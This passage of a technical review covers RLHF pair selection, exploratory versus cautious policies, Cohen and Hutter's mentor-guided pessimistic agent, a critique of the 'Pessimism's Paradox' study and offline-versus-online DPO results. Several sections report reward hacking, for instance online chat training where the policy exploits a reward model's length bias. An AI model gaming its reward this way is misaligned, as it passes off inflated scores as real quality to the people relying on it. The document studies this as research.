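Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report more directly relevant results in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models, used an ensemble to select a pair, and had another language model label it. They then used the datasets to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO column averages four tests, which cover mathematics, following instructions, factual accuracy and chat.

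| Selection rule | DPO policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Reversed double Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Infomax was worse than random selection for DPO and about equal to it for the reward model. The last two rules, which Melikidze and colleagues introduced, did much better. The reversed version pairs the best response under one sampled reward function with the worst under another. The final rule picks the pair whose gap in quality could be largest, given the uncertainty. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better DPO policies than 60,000 randomly selected pairs.

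Melikidze and colleagues explain that DPO learns more from two responses that clearly differ in quality than from two good responses of similar quality. A pair can therefore be informative about the reward function and still be a poor training example for the policy. Liu and colleagues similarly note that the evenly matched pairs chosen by double Thompson sampling give the policy a weaker training signal.

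Asghari and colleagues largely avoid this conflict by using different pairs for the two purposes. The simulator, standing in for people, labels the most uncertain pair, and the reward model trains on it. The policy learns from that pair and from the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, which form a clear contrast and need no label.

A selection rule can only choose among responses that the policy generates. In the running example with β = 0.1, greedy sampling produces C about 0.25% of the time while C remains underrated. Drawing 16 responses raises the chance of getting C at least once to about 4% per prompt, so even a perfect rule could select C for labelling on only about one prompt in 25.

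## Cautious behaviour and continued learning in one system

In the running example, a pessimistic learner gives A and never corrects its estimate of C, while an optimistic learner finds C but first gives people B about a hundred times. Most of this conflict disappears if paid labellers, rather than users, read the uncertain responses. The developer then needs a query policy, which generates responses for labelling, and a deployment policy, which answers users.

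Suppose the deployment policy picks the response with the highest lower bound, so users get A. Meanwhile, labellers compare B with A and C with A 100 times each, which corrects the estimates for B and C. C's lower bound is now 1.1, above A's 0.9, so the deployment policy switches to C. Users never see B, and the developer pays for 200 comparisons. This works only if labellers judge responses as users would, on prompts similar to those users write.

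### Separate policies for asking and answering

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses two policies in training. The "main agent" is the best KL-penalised policy for the current reward estimate. The "enhancer" stays fairly close to the main agent while looking for responses whose value relative to the main agent's is most uncertain. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) explains that the main agent only exploits existing data, so it needs either a steady supply of new information or an original dataset with good coverage, and such a dataset is unlikely in practice.

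The closeness limit can prevent the enhancer from exploring where uncertainty is greatest. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the main agent in the running example gives B 98% of the time. The difference in value between B and C is uncertain by about ±1.8, compared with ±1.3 for B and A, so the enhancer should favour C. But a policy that always gave C would have a KL divergence of about 10 from the main agent, so a tight limit would rule it out.

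Xiong and colleagues use pessimism only for offline learning. In their online method, the main agent uses its estimates without lowering them for uncertainty. A developer could still compute a pessimistic deployment policy from the labels that an exploratory query policy collects, as long as the confidence intervals account for how the learner chose its comparisons.

### Dual active learning

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) combines exploratory questions with a cautious policy. The learner has a pool of prompts, each with two responses, and a budget for T labels. It chooses which pair of responses to ask about and which labeller to ask.

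They assume that the reward is linear in known features, with unknown weights θ. Each labeller has a reliability ρ, which can vary with the subject, and prefers the first response with probability

p = σ(ρ · θ·z)

where z is the difference between the two responses' features. One label then adds p(1 − p) · ρ² · zzᵀ to the information about θ. At each step, the learner picks the pair and labeller that most increase the determinant of the total information matrix, gets the label and refits θ. A larger determinant means a smaller confidence ellipsoid around the estimated weights. Statisticians call a choice of data that maximises the determinant a D-optimal design.

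A less reliable labeller can be more informative. If two responses differ in value by 3, a labeller with ρ = 2 almost always picks the better one, so the choice reveals little about the size of the gap. The factor p(1 − p)ρ² is then 0.010, compared with 0.045 for a labeller with ρ = 1. For a gap of 0.5, the more reliable labeller is more informative, with a factor of 0.79 compared with 0.24.

When the labels run out, the learner computes the policy with the best worst-case value over the confidence ellipsoid, much as Zhu and colleagues do for randomly chosen comparisons. For large enough T, its loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

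2D · √((C₁/T) · [d · log(e + C₂T/d) + log(2/δ)])

Here d is the number of features, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and D measures how much uncertainty about the best policy's value remains under the design. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the loss shrinks as 1/√T. Random comparisons achieve the same rate, so any advantage from active selection must come from its effect on D.

A D-optimal design often reduces D, but not always. With two features, a design that provides information of 9 about the first weight and 0.5 about the second has a larger determinant than one that provides 4 and 1. But the first design leaves 41% more uncertainty about the second weight, which may matter for the best policy.

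In a simulation with 20 labellers and 1,000 labels, the average error in the estimated weights was 1.25 when the learner chose both pairs and labellers. It was 1.48 when the learner chose only pairs, 2.16 when it chose only labellers, and 3.30 when it chose both at random. The pessimistic policy's loss followed the predicted 1/√T curve from about 700 labels onwards.

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on PRISM, a dataset that records who made each judgement. They used features from the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model and a budget of 5,000 labels. Each learned reward model then picked one of the two to four existing responses to each question, and the researchers averaged the scores people had given the chosen responses.

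| Choice of labels | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and labellers chosen actively | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Only labellers chosen actively | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Only pairs chosen actively | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Both random | 68.7 | 69.3 |

The gains over random choice are statistically significant but only 0.5 to 1.0 points. This test used the response with the highest estimated reward, so it evaluates the choice of labels rather than the pessimistic policy. The method also requires each labeller's reliability, which takes preference data to estimate.

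Dual active learning collects all its labels before it computes the policy. It selects from a fixed pool, so it will not find C unless C is already in the pool.

### When users supply the labels

Sometimes the feedback comes from users, and one policy has to both act cautiously and keep learning. In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) study a bandit learner that starts with past data and then observes the reward of each option it picks. By default it picks the option with the highest lower bound on reward, and it picks the one with the highest upper bound only when its exploration budget is positive.

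The learner sets a benchmark slightly below its safe option's initial lower bound. Each safe round, past or future, adds that small difference to the budget. Each exploratory round subtracts the amount by which the lower bound of the option tried falls short of the benchmark.

In the running example, the benchmark is 0.85, and A's lower bound is 0.05 above it. B's lower bound is 0.1, so trying B once could leave the learner 0.75 below the benchmark. If the learner has only ten rounds, giving A in the other nine would make up just 0.45 of that at A's lower bound, so it gives A instead of trying B. With 17 rounds or more, it can try B immediately.

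Let b be the statistical uncertainty about the average value of the policy that produced the past data, and let αb be the difference between the safe option's lower bound and the benchmark. If the number of rounds is known, the learner loses at most (1 + α)b per round, on average, compared with that earlier policy. Its regret relative to the best option has a bound similar to the optimistic rule's, plus a term of order K · log(K/δ)/(αb) for K options. With a larger α, the learner can therefore lose more but learns faster, and with α = 0 it is purely pessimistic. In Sentenac and colleagues' experiments, values between 0.1 and 1 worked best.

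This budget limits the total loss but doesn't protect each user, since some of them still get B.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, propose Thompson sampling as a compromise. They prove that pure pessimism can lead to regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and that sudden optimism can cause a large loss in the very first round. For Thompson sampling in problems with a linear structure, regret over T online steps is at most proportional to

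√(N/C + T) − √(N/C)

where N is the size of the offline dataset and C measures how poorly it covers the best policies. The offline data act like N/C steps of earlier experience. With N/C = 10,000 and T = 100, the expression is 0.5, compared with 10 for a learner that starts with no data.

The guarantee is an average over the problems possible under the learner's prior, so a particular learner can be unlucky. In the running example, Thompson sampling starts by favouring B, so its first response is worth 0.50 on average, half as much as the pessimist's. Hu and colleagues accept this limitation because they think the dilemma cannot be solved in the worst case. An option with few past trials may be very good or very bad, and no rule can ensure that the learner tries it if it is good and avoids it if it is bad.

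### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A pessimistic agent can also learn from someone else's exploration. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe.

The agent starts with two countable lists, one of world-models and one of possible mentor policies, and gives each entry a prior probability. Each world-model predicts observations and rewards from the history so far. Cohen and Hutter assume that the lists contain the true world-model and the mentor's actual policy, and that every reward the agent observes exceeds some positive minimum. They don't assume that situations repeat or that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

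At each step, the agent collects world-models, from most to least probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold s, such as 95%. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over this set. It then draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random from its current beliefs and calculates the value of following that mentor policy in that world-model. If this exceeds the worst-case value of its own policy by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses when that worst-case value is zero.

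Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run, with probability 1, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's and the chance of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 0.5, and the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

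Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let w be the prior probability of the true world-model. For any event E that is simple enough to compute, the list also contains a rival model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. Let c be the rival's prior probability divided by w. Until E happens, both models predict the same things, so no data can change this ratio. If s is high enough, the rival stays in the agent's set and gives any action that causes E a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent itself is the first to cause E is at most

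(1 − s) / (c · w)

The main attraction of the result is that the designers don't have to know what E is. But the required pessimism can be extreme. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, keeping this probability below 1% requires s to be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a period in which the mentor makes every decision can raise w, but this leaves c unchanged, so s would have to be 0.99999 even with w close to 1.

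The theorem applies to both catastrophes and improvements. If nobody has ever given response C, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't give it before the mentor does. The mentor's actions have real consequences, unlike a labeller's judgement of a draft.

Nobody could run this agent on a realistic problem, because the calculations are intractable. The performance results also hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor. Finally, the agent observes true rewards, so the theorems don't cover a reward model that has learned labellers' mistakes.

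### Testing "Pessimism's Paradox"

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a cautious start in offline training makes later online training less safe. Many developers train in this order expecting the opposite. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β. They then continued training each version online on GSM8K mathematics problems, rewarding it with the average score of three smaller reward models. They measured true performance as the share of correct final answers.

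| Offline β | Damage score | Disagreement between reward models | Change in entropy during online training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 | −0.004 |
| 1.0 | 43.0 | 2.03 | about 0 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 | +0.0025 |

Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β lowers the policy's entropy (how varied its output is), so the policy produces responses on which the reward models disagree, and that online training then exploits this disagreement.

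The evidence for this is weak. Three settings can fall in six possible orders, so a perfect increase would happen by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues report p < 0.05 for the increase, but three points are too few for any significance test to give that result. They also fit a curve with three free parameters to the same points and use it to recommend keeping β below about 1.08, though they acknowledge that such a curve would fit any three points exactly.

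The damage score has a more serious problem. It divides the estimated reward and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the second ratio from the first, and adds up the difference wherever it is positive. Before dividing, it adds about 0.00000012 to each starting value to avoid division by zero. For β = 0.31, the difference reaches −3 × 10⁶, probably because the first measured accuracy was zero. A later accuracy of 36% would then give a ratio of about 3 million.

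A negative difference means that accuracy has risen more than the estimated reward since the first measurement. This is the opposite of reward hacking, although Sahoo and colleagues interpret it as the reward model overestimating performance. The difference was negative for most of training, and the damage score counts those steps as zero. The low score at β = 0.31 may therefore be due to chance in the first measurement.

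The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the measurements either. All three policies started with an entropy of about 0.81 to 0.82, and the most conservative one became slightly more varied during online training. Its responses were also closer to the reward models' training data than those of the least conservative policy (a distance of 0.163 versus 0.175).

Sahoo and colleagues set out to prove that entropy can't rise as β increases, but their derivation ends with the result that it can't fall. The derivation also leaves out the reference policy's contribution to entropy, which is harmless only if that policy is uniform. In general, entropy can rise or fall as β increases. In the running example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases entropy from 0.09 to 1.02 when the reference policy is uniform. When the reference policy gives A 98% of the time, the same change reduces entropy from 0.65 to 0.11.

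Even a reliable damage score would not isolate the effect of offline training, because the three runs used different values of β, which also set the strength of the KL penalty during the online stage.

A convincing replication would use the same online penalty for every starting policy, or vary the offline and online settings independently. Sahoo and colleagues themselves recommend five to eight values of β and at least three random seeds. With five values, a perfect ordering would occur by chance once in 120 times. The replication should include other model families and report estimated reward and accuracy separately, without dividing by a starting value that may be zero. To test the mechanism, it would also need to vary the policy's entropy while holding its starting accuracy fixed.

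### From offline to online preference training

There is better evidence on whether online training helps at all. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and separately on chat, where an existing reward model supplied the scores. GPT-4o judged the chat responses.

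| Training method | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| DPO, generating policy replaced every 10 updates | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

The policy that generates responses can apparently lag slightly behind the one being trained, which is encouraging for developers who want to keep the two roles separate. A lag of up to 100 updates did no harm on mathematics (58.9%) but made training unstable on chat.

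The chat experiment collected no new human labels, so it could not correct the reward model. Responses grew longer as the policy exploited the reward model's bias towards length, and Lanchantin and colleagues had to adjust for length when choosing which version to keep. Online training on chat alone also reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%.

Those experiments compared offline with online training, whereas *Olmo 3* (2025) tested offline training followed by online training. Its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 71.9% across a set of benchmarks when reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning directly, and 74.1% with a DPO stage in between. The DPO model had lower entropy than the fine-tuned one, yet it was more likely to solve competition mathematics problems within a fixed number of attempts. A low-entropy policy therefore doesn't necessarily have less left to discover.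 The averages come from a single run, and the experiment did not vary β.

*Thomson* (2026) also uses offline DPO to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. A skill the model lacks at the start can limit what it later explores, so its developers chose the mix of DPO data by the geometric mean of scores on many tasks, which penalises a very low score on any one of them.

*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives more direct evidence against entropy as the explanation. It compares models prepared by supervised fine-tuning with models prepared by on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model guides the student on the student's own responses. Starting models with similar entropy improved by different amounts in later reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models stopped improving within 100 steps, while the distilled ones were still improving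 at step 260. Among the distilled models, the most accurate starting model also finished highest, at 43.1%. The rewards here, and most of those in *Olmo 3*, came from checking answers, so neither result shows how a cautious start affects the exploitation of a learned reward model.
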